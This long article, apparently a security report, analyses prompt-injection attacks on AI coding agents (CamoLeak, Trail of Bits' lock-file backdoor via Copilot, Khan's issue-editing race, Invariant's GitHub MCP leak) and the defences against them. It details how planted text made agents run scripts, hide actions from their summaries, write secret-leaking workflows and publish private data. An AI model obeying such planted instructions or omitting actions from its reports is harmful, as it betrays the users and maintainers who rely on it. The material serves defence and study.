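GitLab rated the flaw 3.5 on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. The low score seems fair for what rogerace showed. The attacker needed an account, a member who asked for a review, and a discussion that already mentioned a confidential issue. The attack exposed only the issue's title, though that could still reveal a lot if it named an unfixed security flaw.

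### CamoLeak and GitHub Copilot Chat

In June 2025, Legit Security found a similar weakness in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code and pull requests on GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the weakness a CVSS score of 9.6. The weakness became public on 8 October, the date of the earliest coverage listed in the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

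The attacker hid instructions in the description of a pull request. GitHub notified the repository's owner about the pull request, but the notification didn't show the hidden text. When a different user opened the pull request and asked Copilot Chat to explain it, Copilot followed the instructions. In one test it recommended a malicious package, as Duo had. Copilot also had that user's permissions, so the instructions could make it access the user's private repositories.

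Legit Security first extracted private data through a link that the victim had to click. An image could have sent the data without a click, but GitHub already had a defence much like the one GitLab had just added. GitHub's content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from sites outside GitHub's control.

GitHub lets projects show images from other sites, for example in a README file, but it rewrites each image's address so that its own server, called Camo, fetches the image for the reader. Each rewritten address contains a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can produce, and Camo rejects any address without a valid one. Copilot could not create a signed address containing stolen text, so the method that had worked on Duo failed.

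Legit Security got around this by having GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol in advance, then including the whole set in the hidden instructions. Copilot spelled out the private text as a row of these images. The browser contacted only GitHub, but Camo fetched the images from Legit Security's server, where the order of the requests revealed the text. The signatures could not prevent the leak because every address was valid.

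Legit Security used this method, which only required the victim to ask a question, to extract the description of an undisclosed security flaw from an issue in a private project. It also had Copilot search the victim's code for a key to Amazon's cloud services and leak the result.

The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies CamoLeak as an incident with realised harm. That overstates the evidence in Legit Security's account, which describes the company's own demonstrations and mentions no outside victim. The flaw's score of 9.6 measures how severe its effects could be, not whether anyone had exploited it.

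By 14 August, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, including legitimate ones. The browser therefore no longer makes image requests whose order could reveal data. This fix is blunter than GitLab's list of trusted sites, but such a list would not have stopped CamoLeak, because every image came through a GitHub server.

Legit Security doesn't describe any change to the text that Copilot Chat reads. Turning off images doesn't affect a recommendation to install a malicious package, because the recommendation is only text. It also doesn't affect the link that Legit Security used before it found a way to use images, though the victim has to click that link.

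## An issue that made GitHub Copilot add a backdoor

A coding agent edits the project's files itself, so planted text can get malicious code into a pull request without anyone copying it there. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on GitHub's Copilot agent on 6 August 2025, using an issue that any stranger could have filed.

Trail of Bits wrote a small web application as the target, a questionnaire that recommends a security company. Trail of Bits' *copilot-prompt-injection-demo* shows that the application is written in Python and depends on uv, a program that downloads and installs a Python project's packages. Copilot's agent was still in public preview that July.

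### From the feature request to the pull request

In the issue's visible text, the attacker thanked the maintainer for the tool and asked for Spanish and French versions. Translating a web application usually means adding a library, so the pull request would have an innocent reason to change the project's list of packages. The attacker hid a second text in the image markup that GitHub's filter had missed.

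Trail of Bits then acted as the maintainer and assigned the issue to Copilot, which received both texts. Copilot installed a translation library and followed the hidden text by running a command that downloaded a script from a GitHub repository and immediately executed it. The script changed the file uv uses to locate the project's packages. Copilot also added the two languages and opened a pull request that looked like ordinary translation work.

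Trail of Bits wanted the model to do as little as possible, so Copilot only had to run one command. The script and a ready-made package then added the backdoor, without Copilot writing it. Training a model to refuse to write malicious code would do little to prevent this attack, because the hidden text presented the command as a security measure and the model's input contained no malicious code.

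A rule against running scripts straight from the internet would have stopped the attack at this step. It would also block some normal work, such as installing uv by following the test application's own instructions.

### A conversation that never took place

The hidden text imitated part of Copilot's conversation with its user. In this fake exchange, the user interrupted the task to add requirements, including the command, and Copilot agreed to them.

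Trail of Bits had first studied what Copilot receives by opening an issue and asking the agent to write out its context and explain how it distinguished the parts of the conversation. The context Copilot wrote out began with GitHub's standing instructions, followed by the issue's title and description, each enclosed in labelled tags. Copilot also wrote that it was in a chat with a human and would recognise plain labels naming the speakers.

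A model's description of itself can be wrong, so Trail of Bits tested the idea with a harmless instruction. It put an invented exchange about security companies in an issue and asked Copilot Chat what the issue was about. When Trail of Bits then asked for a list of security companies, Copilot followed the instruction in the exchange and named Trail of Bits ten times.

The invented exchange was between the tags that marked where the outsider's text began and ended, but nothing forced the model to treat everything between them as the outsider's text. According to Trail of Bits, GitHub hadn't told the agent what input to expect, and the agent couldn't distinguish genuine tags from ones an outsider had typed. A fake tag announcing a message from the user was therefore as credible as the real tags around it.

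GitHub could make its tags harder to forge, for instance by putting a random word in each one, but that wouldn't have been enough here. The invented exchange didn't include a fake tag closing the issue, so the model would still have had to ignore the planted instructions while carrying out the translation request next to them.

Trail of Bits included Copilot's consent in the exchange because it thought an agent that seems to have agreed already is less likely to refuse later. This is plausible, but Trail of Bits reported no comparison with a version that left the consent out. The hidden text also gave Copilot a reason not to mention the script in its plans and summaries, so a maintainer who relied on them would have been reading an account that the attacker had influenced.

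GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* acknowledges that a malicious issue could also trick Copilot in a code editor into secretly performing sensitive actions. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, the GitHub researcher who investigated this, found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to his test attacks, but he could still trick it reliably.

### The altered address in the lock file

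A Python project states its requirements loosely, for example by asking for any recent version of a translation library. That library may need other packages, which need others in turn. A lock file records the exact version chosen for each package. Astral, which develops uv, recommends keeping this file in the repository so that every machine installs the same versions. The installer writes the file, and developers rarely edit it by hand.

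Each entry in uv's lock file also includes a download address and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the package's contents. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, tested how uv uses the address. Its author published a package on the test version of PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and locked it as a dependency. After he removed the package from the registry, uv still installed it, because uv downloaded directly from the address in the lock file. Of the four Python package managers he tested, only uv stored direct addresses and skipped the registry.

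Anyone who can change an address in this file can therefore choose what uv installs under a familiar package's name. Trail of Bits' script pointed a legitimate dependency's entry to a malicious copy. The hash would not prevent this, because it confirms that the download matches the lock file, and someone who can edit the address can also edit the hash next to it.

Once the application loaded the altered package, the package checked incoming web requests for a particular header, a field that a browser sends with a request but doesn't normally show to its user. If the header was present, the application ran the header's contents as a command. An attacker who could reach the application over the web could therefore control it. Trail of Bits ran the backdoored application on a local machine and retrieved the system's file of user accounts with a single request.

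In Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* (2019), Liran Tal had already made the same kind of change by hand to a JavaScript project's lock file. His pull request replaced the source of a small package with his own GitHub repository. Tal pointed out that GitHub collapses diffs longer than a couple of hundred lines, and that 500 changed lines are few for a lock file. Reviewers also see little point in reading a machine-written file. They expect the lock file to change when a pull request adds a library, so they can miss one wrong address among many legitimate edits.

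The danger depends on the kind of software the project makes. Tal notes that when someone installs a JavaScript library, the installer ignores the library's lock file, so a malicious entry mainly endangers the library's developers. Operators of a web application often install from its lock file, so a malicious entry can reach the public server.

### Why the network allowlist let the script through

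Copilot's agent runs behind a firewall that permits connections only to an approved list of sites. GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent*, which dates from the preview, describes the firewall as a way to manage the risk of leaking code or other sensitive information. Trail of Bits instead used a permitted connection to download a script.

Trail of Bits found the firewall's list of allowed sites in the detailed log of a Copilot run. It included raw.githubusercontent.com, where GitHub serves individual files from public repositories. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a file there, so Trail of Bits placed its script in an ordinary repository and gave Copilot the address. The firewall allowed the download.

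The allowlist identifies the company that runs the server but not who wrote the file. CamoLeak had exploited the same gap through GitHub's image server. Package registries have the same problem because anyone can publish on PyPI.

GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), published three weeks before the demonstration, describes settings that let project owners reject the recommended list, add their own sites or turn the firewall off. But rejecting the recommended list may not have blocked the script. GitHub says the firewall always allows some hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub, and the site with the script may have been one of them.

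A shorter list would have made the legitimate task harder, even if it had worked. Copilot needed a new library for the translations, and the recommended list lets it download packages from registries such as PyPI. An owner can add PyPI back, or allow a single path on a site instead of the whole domain. A project could use such a path to limit downloads from that site to one trusted repository, but only if no broader entry already allows the rest of the site.

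### The demonstration and the five preconditions

The attack met two of the five preconditions in circumstances that an outsider would also find on a real project. Trail of Bits either set up the other three itself or did not measure them.

| Precondition | What happened in the demonstration | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The hidden text was in the body of an issue on a public repository | Whether GitHub's present filter would remove it |
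| Start | Trail of Bits assigned its own issue to Copilot | How often a maintainer would assign such an issue |
| Following | Copilot ran the command and left the script out of its account | How often the attack succeeds |
| Rights | Copilot could run commands, reach the script and change files on its branch | Little, for a project with the default settings of the time |
| Acceptance | Trail of Bits had no independent reviewer | How often a reviewer would accept the change |

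Trail of Bits tried to make the attack reliable and explained each choice, but it published no success rate. The public pull request proves that Copilot could follow the hidden text. It doesn't show how many attempts this took.

The chance that a maintainer starts the agent is also hard to judge from a test application. Translations are a reasonable task to give an agent, and the visible part of the issue contained nothing suspicious. But a real maintainer might not want the feature or might prefer to write it themselves. An attacker could tailor the request to what a project seemed to need, but would have to do some research on each target.

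The last step of the attack, in which the maintainer accepts the pull request, is the least tested. Trail of Bits describes what happens next, but the main branch of its archived repository contains a single commit, so the company apparently never merged the change. It left the issue and the pull request online and invited readers to see whether they would have caught the attack. This is a useful exercise but a poor measure of ordinary review, because readers of the article already know there is a backdoor.

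A reviewer might also install the malicious package before deciding whether to merge. The application's instructions include a uv command that installs its packages using the lock file. A reviewer who ran it on Copilot's branch to see the French version would have downloaded the altered package to their own computer. The demonstrated backdoor is triggered by a web request, which an outsider often can't send to a developer's machine, but a different malicious package could act as soon as the application loaded it.

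### GitHub's response and later changes

GitHub doesn't appear to have published a response to this demonstration. Trail of Bits doesn't mention reporting the problem to GitHub before publication or describe a fix. By contrast, GitHub paid for Guan's later report, and Legit Security described how GitHub had fixed CamoLeak.

Some later changes are relevant to the attack, although their descriptions don't mention it. The most relevant is the rule against hidden text that Zhade described in November 2025. If the filter now catches the image markup, it would stop this version of the attack at the first step, but no published repeat of the test confirms that it does. SecurityWeek reported that Guan's later attack on Copilot also bypassed the firewall.

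In August 2026, a year after this demonstration, GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, still included raw.githubusercontent.com, the domain through which the script arrived. Since 2026, administrators have been able to set the firewall for all of an organisation's repositories at once (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, each repository still uses its own settings, so a project that changes nothing keeps the same exposure.

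GitHub says Copilot now also checks newly added packages against the GitHub Advisory Database, which records known malware and vulnerabilities. That would help if the agent added a package already known to be malicious. But the altered package in this attack used a legitimate package's name, and a copy made for a single attack is unlikely to be in any database.

Copilot's separate review feature also checks the agent's changes. But GitHub excludes dependency management files from these reviews and gives the lock files of two JavaScript package managers as examples. The exclusion presumably also covers uv's lock file, which human reviewers tend to skip too.

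The agent's session log, which is now linked from each of Copilot's commits, may be more useful to a suspicious reviewer. The hidden text included an instruction to leave the script out of Copilot's descriptions, but the log should still contain the command Copilot ran. A reviewer would have to open the log and recognise that a translation task didn't need a download.

### Checks that would have caught the change

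Programs can easily check lock files, which people find tedious to read. Tal wrote a tool, lockfile-lint, that checks that every package in a lock file comes from an approved site over an encrypted connection. A project can run it automatically on each pull request. Tal's examples cover JavaScript, so a project that uses uv would need an equivalent check. That check would have rejected the altered address if it pointed outside the approved registry.

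An approved address doesn't make a package safe, because an attacker can publish on the registry too. The checker can also be faulty. OSV's *CVE-2025-4759* (2025) describes a flaw in the library behind lockfile-lint that let a different package pass the address check. Version 5.9.2 of the library fixed the flaw.

Python developers discussed stronger checks in a forum thread, *How to validate lock files for security?* One check compares each hash in the lock file with the hash that PyPI publishes for that package and version. A malicious copy has a different hash wherever the attacker stores it, so this check would have exposed the altered package. The check doesn't help if the package on PyPI is itself malicious, but that would endanger everyone who uses the package.

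Another participant suggested that reviewers read only the short, human-written list of requirements and have a program regenerate the lock file from it. An altered address would then show up as a difference between the two lock files. Someone objected that there is little point in accepting a contributor's lock file if the project has to recreate it. Another suggestion was to avoid this duplication by having the project's own automated job build the lock file and add it to the pull request. In the Trail of Bits case, the job would have replaced the altered file with a clean one if it started from the project's earlier lock file rather than Copilot's. The job also has to avoid running code from the packages it is checking, because that code could interfere with the result.

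uv has a command that reports whether a lock file is up to date. Astral explains that this depends on whether the locked versions still satisfy the project's requirements. An entry can pass this check with the wrong download address, so a pass isn't evidence that the addresses are genuine. An early form of the check also skipped packages from a registry, on the assumption that they never change.

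Several people have proposed restricting who may change the lock file. Tal advised projects to accept lock file changes only from core maintainers, and a participant in the Python thread would refuse them from outsiders. In the Copilot attack, an outsider had determined part of the pull request's contents, but the project's own agent submitted it at a maintainer's request. Such a rule would therefore have helped only if the project distrusted the agent's changes as much as a stranger's.

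A project can require pull requests, including Copilot's, to pass any of these checks before merging. The results don't depend on whether the model recognised the hidden text as an attack. However, the checks are all specific to lock files. If the script had put the backdoor in the application's own code, the reviewer would have had to find it there, though people are more likely to read that part of a pull request.

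## An issue changed after it was assigned to Copilot

In the Trail of Bits attack, a maintainer could have found the hidden instructions by opening the issue's raw text before assigning it to Copilot. In May 2025, the security researcher Adnan Khan found an attack on Copilot that this check would not catch. His *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes how an issue's author could change the text in the few seconds between a maintainer assigning the issue and Copilot reading it. Copilot then wrote an automated job that gave the author the project's stored passwords and keys, even if nobody merged Copilot's changes.

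### The gap between assigning and reading

GitHub released the agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025, and Khan reported the flaw two days later. To get malicious text past a maintainer, the attacker relied on this sequence:

1. The attacker opened an issue with a reasonable request.
2. A maintainer read the issue and assigned it to Copilot.
3. The attacker changed the text before Copilot read it.
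4. Copilot started work on the changed text.
5. The attacker restored the original text and deleted the edit from the issue's history.

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a system checks something and uses it later without detecting that it has changed in between. In a textbook case, a program confirms that a user may open a file, and the user swaps in a different file of the same name before the program opens it. With Copilot, the maintainer did the checking by reading the issue, and Copilot used the text a moment later. François Proulx of Boost Security, who found the flaw independently, put the gap at about three seconds in *Split-Second Side Doors* (2025). Few people could edit the issue that quickly, but a script watching it could.

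Careful reading could not have prevented this attack, because the malicious text didn't exist when the maintainer read the issue. Even the raw text from GitHub's API would have shown the same harmless request. Checking again later wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker had restored the original text. Khan considers this more severe than ordinary hidden text, which people could find by checking, though most wouldn't check.

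Because the maintainer had already assigned the issue, the attacker could have left the new instruction visible, but Khan's demonstration hid it in the address of a link. Khan found that image descriptions also worked, and says GitHub has since patched that technique. This suggests that GitHub's filter now covers more than HTML comments and invisible characters. Trail of Bits used different markup, so it's still unclear whether the filter catches that version.

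### The workflow on Copilot's branch

Khan's issue visibly asked for a document about humane software development. The added instruction asked for a common kind of CI workflow, one that checks the style of incoming pull requests. The workflow Copilot wrote passed the project's secrets to a component the attacker controlled. In GitHub Actions, secrets are the passwords and keys a project stores for its automated jobs, such as the key for publishing new versions.

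When someone opens a pull request from a fork on GitHub, the resulting workflows usually run without the project's secrets and with a read-only token. The exception is workflows triggered by the `pull_request_target` event. These can use the project's secrets, and their token may be able to change the repository, even if an outsider opened the pull request. Projects use this event for jobs such as adding labels to outsiders' pull requests.

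GitHub (2026) describes this event as one of the most commonly misused triggers in GitHub Actions. The usual mistake is to write a workflow that runs on the event and then executes a stranger's code. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". An attacker normally has to find a project that has already made the mistake, but Khan had Copilot add the vulnerable workflow.

The attacker then had to make the workflow run. Copilot had committed it to a new branch, and anyone could open a pull request from a fork and target that branch instead of the main one. GitHub took the workflow from the target branch, so it ran the file Copilot had just written. The attacker received every secret available to the repository and a token with full write access.

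A maintainer could have rejected Copilot's pull request before the lock-file backdoor reached the project's users, but a workflow that ran on the unmerged branch might already have leaked the secrets.

Copilot's branch limit and firewall didn't stop the attack either. Copilot's branch was in the project's own repository, and GitHub Actions trusts such branches more than forks. The workflow ran as a separate job outside Copilot's environment, so the firewall didn't restrict it.

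The attack also depended on Copilot's permission to create workflow files. Proulx points out that the standard token in GitHub Actions cannot add or change these files, even if it can write to the rest of the repository. If GitHub had restricted Copilot in the same way, Copilot could have followed the planted instruction but would have been unable to push the workflow.

Khan's demonstration shows that the steps worked together. He doesn't report how often Copilot followed the instruction, and neither he nor Proulx reports that anyone used the flaw against a real project.

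### Why the approval rule didn't apply

GitHub had foreseen that Copilot might write a dangerous workflow. In April 2025, it announced that "Copilot authored events" would no longer start workflows automatically (GitHub, 2025). Someone with write access would have to approve each run, as with many pull requests from forks. When GitHub launched the agent a month later, it told users that workflows "won't run without your approval".

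The rule was narrower than that promise because it depended on who triggered a workflow. The attacker triggered this one by opening a pull request, so GitHub didn't treat the run as Copilot's, even though Copilot had written the workflow. The workflow started without waiting for approval.

Khan contrasts this design with Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's packages. Workflows that Dependabot triggers get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, because an update may contain malicious code. For Copilot, GitHub let workflows run with full privileges and relied on a person to approve them. Restrictions like Dependabot's would have limited the damage in Khan's attack only if they had covered every workflow on Copilot's branch, whoever triggered it.

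### What GitHub fixed in 2025

GitHub made three changes that each blocked a different part of the attack. The first two were responses to reports about Copilot, and the third was a general change to GitHub Actions.

| Date | Change | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | Pull requests into a branch created by Copilot no longer start workflows through `pull_request_target` | Change an issue after a maintainer assigns it |
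| July 2025 | GitHub fixes the race between assignment and reading | Hide instructions in the issue from the start |
| 8 December 2025 | `pull_request_target` always uses the workflow from the project's default branch | Run a malicious workflow if the project merges it |

The first fix came two days after Khan's report. His timeline dates it to 23 May, but elsewhere in the article he gives 22 May. The full attack therefore worked for at most about four days after the agent's release. Copilot could still receive a changed issue for several more weeks, but an outsider could no longer use this event to run the workflow Copilot wrote.

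Khan doesn't explain how GitHub fixed the race in July. GitHub now says Copilot receives an issue's title, description and existing comments "at assignment time". If GitHub saves a copy of the text at that moment, a later edit cannot affect the task.

A smaller gap may remain before the assignment. Suppose a maintainer reads an issue, its author edits it, and the maintainer assigns it without noticing that the page is out of date. Copilot would receive the edited text even if GitHub saved the text at the moment of assignment. This would be harder to exploit, because an outsider can see when a maintainer assigns an issue but not when the maintainer reads it.

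The December change also protects projects that don't use Copilot. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced it on 7 November and gave a different reason. Projects had been fixing vulnerable workflows on their main branch but leaving old copies on other branches, where attackers could still run them. Always using the default branch also prevents an outsider from using the `pull_request_target` event to run a new workflow on an unmerged branch, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

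For this event, review before merging now defends against a malicious workflow. It also helps other companies' agents, which Khan says cannot use the approval rule that GitHub built for Copilot. He argues that GitHub should let other developers apply the rule to their own agents.

In June 2026, GitHub tightened the event's defaults again. A new version of the standard component for downloading a project's code blocks common forms of pwn request. This change would have done little against Khan's attack, because the planted instruction determined the workflow's contents and the secrets went to a different component.

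### The report that remained open

On 22 May 2025, the day after his first report, Khan told GitHub about another way to achieve a similar result. He hasn't published the details and says he will once GitHub has fixed it. In October he asked for an update, and GitHub's bug bounty team said it would check with the engineers. Khan tested the attack again on 2 December and found that it still worked.

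That test came six days before the change to `pull_request_target` took effect, so it doesn't show whether the change also blocked the second attack. Khan published his article in January 2026, after the change, but withheld the details, which were still missing in July 2026.

The open report seems to conflict with Khan's statement that Copilot users are no longer at risk from attackers who change issues and run workflows without approval. The second attack may need more help from the victim, which could explain the conflict. Khan says the first report was rated "High" severity because the maintainer only had to assign an issue, which is the normal way to use the agent. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference.

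### The same flaw in bots without a language model

Proulx reported the Copilot flaw on 3 June 2025, and GitHub marked his report as a duplicate the next day. When he asked on 10 November, GitHub confirmed that it had fixed the problem. The attack he describes also ends with a workflow that runs on `pull_request_target`. If Khan's dates are right, that step should no longer have worked by 3 June. Proulx doesn't say when he ran his test, so he may have run it before the first fix.

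Both researchers already knew this type of flaw from ordinary automation. On 2 May, more than two weeks before GitHub released the Copilot agent, Khan had published an article about a race condition in Dependabot's own CI. Proulx had found another in a bot that NVIDIA used for its CUDA Quantum project. When a maintainer approved a stranger's pull request for testing, the bot copied the code into the project's repository, but the stranger could replace the code after the approval and before the bot copied it.

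NVIDIA fixed this by requiring the maintainer's approval to name a specific commit. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so replacement code has a different identifier and the approval doesn't apply to it. GitHub could similarly record which version of an issue the maintainer's page displayed and refuse to start Copilot on any other. That would also prevent a possible attack in which someone edits the issue after the maintainer reads it but before they assign it.

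Comparing times is another option, but it is easier to get wrong. The Jupyter Notebook project had tried to stop a similar attack by checking whether a stranger had changed a pull request after a maintainer's comment. Proulx found that the check read the time of the last change from the wrong place, got no value and let the job continue. An earlier researcher had approved this fix, and Proulx heard that people at GitHub Security Lab had also checked it. Jupyter disabled the workflow on 5 November 2025. Proulx recommends that such checks stop the job whenever they receive an unexpected value.

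### A weakness or a vulnerability

Khan calls the race a vulnerability but prompt injection only a weakness. In his view, the person who gives an agent a task is responsible for checking the task's text. GitHub likewise doesn't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. The race was different because it made the maintainer's check useless, and only GitHub could fix that. GitHub paid Khan a bounty for the report on 31 July 2025.

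The distinction makes sense if it is based on what GitHub can fix. Ordinary code can ensure that Copilot receives the text the maintainer assigned and that an event uses the right workflow file, regardless of how the model behaves. No comparable change can ensure that Copilot recognises every harmful request, and Khan says Copilot will still commit a malicious workflow if someone asks for one.

The distinction between text a maintainer could have found and text that was impossible to see is less convincing as a way to assign responsibility. Khan himself expects most maintainers not to check an image's description or the full address of a link. If a maintainer misses an instruction there, the result may be the same as if it had been impossible to see. This is a reason for GitHub to enforce its own rule that all context should be visible.

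Khan also worries that people will tire of approving Copilot's workflows and automate the approvals. In March 2026, two months after his article, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip this approval, which is still required by default. GitHub explained that waiting for approval slows testing, and warned that workflows may have access to secrets.

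A project that turns it off loses a chance to look at the code and also lets Copilot's pushes start workflows, including ones that Copilot has just written. An attacker would then need only the prompt injection and wouldn't have to open a pull request to trigger the workflow. The December change wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to `pull_request_target`.

Proulx recommends two protections that would still work in such a project. A repository rule can let only administrators change workflow files, so Copilot couldn't add one. The project can also store its most sensitive secrets in a GitHub environment, which releases them to a job only after a designated reviewer approves. Ordinary tests could then run immediately, and only the jobs that need those secrets would wait.

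## Agents connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol

GitHub could fix the race condition that Khan found because it runs both Copilot's agent and the platform where the agent works. Developers also connect other companies' agents to GitHub, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model use outside tools and data. In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, reported an attack in which an issue on a public repository led such an agent to publish information from its user's private repositories.

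### An agent with its user's account

An MCP connection links a client to a server. The client is the application in which a person talks to the model, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The server is a program that provides tools for the model. When the model calls a tool, the client passes the call to the server and adds the result to the model's input.

GitHub's own MCP server turns these calls into ordinary requests to GitHub. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server uses the user's account, so the agent can also see the user's private repositories. GitHub (2026) describes the server as a way to work in any repository the user can access. Its tools can read files, create branches, write files and merge pull requests. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, by contrast, can push to only one branch and cannot merge.

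The access token that the user gives the server limits which repositories the agent can reach. A classic GitHub token with the general repository permission covers every repository its owner can reach, while a fine-grained token can cover only the ones its owner selects. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that the server hides tools that a classic token has no permission to use, but this doesn't reduce the number of repositories the agent can reach. In October, GitLab (2026) made its MCP server generally available, and agents that use it likewise have the same permissions as their user.

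### From a public issue to a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories for personal projects. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant planted an issue on the public repository. It asked for more recognition for the game's author, through a README that described the author and listed the author's other projects. The request was in plain view, so a filter for hidden text wouldn't have removed it.

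The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the repository's open issues. Claude worked through them until it reached the planted one, then read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public repository with what it had found. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. heise online points out that anyone could read these details in the pull request, even though the change never reached the README.

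This attack depended less on the maintainer's judgement than the Trail of Bits attack, where the maintainer had to choose the planted issue for Copilot. The maintainer's request covered all the open issues, including the planted one, so the attacker didn't need to think of a feature the maintainer would want. P(start) therefore depends mainly on how often the maintainer asks an agent about the project's issues.

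Invariant published the whole chat but no success rate. It names only one model, Claude 4 Opus, which it notes was very recent at the time, and it calls the planted text relatively simplistic. Invariant also states that the vulnerability affects any agent that uses GitHub's MCP server, whatever the model. An agent's access and rights don't depend on its model, but only tests on other models, including newer ones, can show whether they follow the planted text.

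### Private data rather than malicious code

The agent committed private data but did not write a backdoor or change how the game worked, so the demonstration is evidence of a leak and only indirect evidence about malicious code.

The agent's permissions would also have let it push malicious code, because a token that lets an agent push text to a README normally lets it push code. The server's file-writing tools take a branch name as an argument, so an agent with a maintainer's token could write directly to the main branch unless the project protects it. The agent could also merge its own pull request if the project's rules allowed this. On a small project without these restrictions, the client's approval prompts might be the only review a change receives.

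It is much less certain that Claude would have written a backdoor. A paragraph about a game's author looks harmless, so training a model to refuse malicious code probably wouldn't stop it from writing one. Trail of Bits got around such training by having Copilot run one command that fetched everything else. GitHub's MCP server doesn't give the model a terminal on the user's computer, though agents in code editors often have one. An agent with only the MCP server would have to include the malicious code in one of its calls, where the model might detect it.

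### Tool calls approved in advance

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm individual tool calls. Invariant argues, without giving figures, that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does. heise online accepts that the attack assumes some recklessness but considers this realistic. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that users who keep the confirmation prompts may tire of them, and that the prompts protect only users who check all the details of each action.

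Some of these prompts would have been more useful than others, since a user who has just asked about open issues has no reason to refuse a call that reads them. The prompt to read a private repository would have been a warning, because the repository's name is one of the call's arguments. The prompt to write to the README would have shown the private information itself. A user could therefore approve reading in advance and still confirm each call that writes. MCP lets a server mark its read-only tools, which helps a client treat reads and writes differently. Confirming writes works better against a leak than against a backdoor, because most people would notice their own salary in an approval window, while a few altered lines of code are easier to miss.

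A user can also remove the tools that write to GitHub. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, and since December 2025 users of the hosted version have been able to enable individual tools. Someone who only wants a summary of the open issues doesn't need the write tools, and without them the agent can't open a pull request like the one that leaked the data. The data could still leak if the client has another tool that can reach the internet.

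### Why a patch to the server would not be enough

Invariant's article explains that the code of GitHub's MCP server is not at fault and that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem in the server. This is more accurate than the article's other description of the finding, as a critical vulnerability in the server. Each call was legitimate, since the server returned a public issue, returned private files to their owner and opened a pull request for someone entitled to open one. Invariant calls a harmful sequence like this a "toxic agent flow". The server receives the calls but not the conversation, so it can't determine whether the user or the issue prompted the agent to read the private repositories.

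In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that he had mainly worried about people connecting several MCP servers, one with access to private data, another that exposed the agent to outsiders' text, and perhaps a third that could send data out. GitHub's server combines all three. This weakens Invariant's claim a little, because every call in the attack passed through that server, which could in principle have detected that a write to a public repository followed a read from a private one.

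To enforce a rule about a sequence of calls, GitHub's server would need to identify which calls belong to the same conversation. In July, GitHub (2026) adopted a new version of MCP that has no sessions, and its server stopped storing session data. Such a rule is now easier to enforce in the client, or in a proxy between the client and the server. GitHub's server also has no access to what other servers send the agent. If the private text comes from the user's email through a different server, GitHub receives only a request to post some text.

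### One repository per session

Invariant's main proposal is to limit an agent to one repository per session. Its product Guardrails can enforce this with a policy that compares the tool calls in a session and reports a violation if two name different repositories or owners. In the demonstration, the agent had already made a call involving the Pacman game's repository, so a call involving a private repository would have violated the policy whether or not the model recognised the attack.

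Invariant says this rule preserves the agent's full functionality within the permitted boundaries, but those boundaries exclude some ordinary work. A developer whose application and library are in separate repositories often has to change both. Under this rule, that would take two sessions, and the developer would have to carry the necessary information between them. The policy also needs to cover tools that don't take a repository's name, such as GitHub's code search, which takes a query and can return results from many repositories.

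The rule doesn't restrict what an agent does within a single repository. If an issue on the Pacman project led the agent to put a backdoor in the game, every call would involve the same repository, so the rule would allow it. The rule would stop the leak that Invariant demonstrated, but not a malicious change like the one Trail of Bits got Copilot to make.

Some private data would also remain exposed, because even a public repository can contain draft releases, unpublished security advisories and security alerts that only people with additional rights can see. An agent with a maintainer's token might read an alert about an unfixed flaw and describe it in a public comment without accessing another repository, though Invariant didn't test this.

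A fine-grained token for one repository imposes much the same boundary. GitHub enforces the token's limits, so they hold in every client and across sessions. *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Britain's environment department, Defra, says government departments must enforce such tokens for local servers to keep agents out of the rest of their code. Invariant considers token permissions too rigid and instead recommends its own Guardrails and MCP-scan, a monitoring tool. Invariant sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its products could help a developer who switches between repositories all day, but someone who works on one project at a time may need only the token. DevClass cautions that Invariant's tools are not a complete fix.

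### What GitHub changed in its server

GitHub has added several protections since the demonstration. The table compares how they apply to a request that an outsider writes in visible text in a public issue.

| Protection | On by default? | Effect on a leak like Invariant's | Effect on malicious code in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking secrets, August 2025 | Yes | Blocks passwords and keys but not the personal data that leaked here | None |
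| Removing hidden text, December 2025 | Yes | None | None |
| Lockdown mode, December 2025 | No | Prevents it if the agent never receives the issue | Prevents it if the agent never receives the issue |
| Data labels, 2026 | No | Prevents it if the client enforces them | None under the policy against leaks |

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. It presented the scanning as a defence against prompt injection but acknowledged that this wouldn't stop leaks of other data. Passwords and keys often have a recognisable format, unlike a salary or a plan to move abroad. The user can also override the scanner when it blocks a call.

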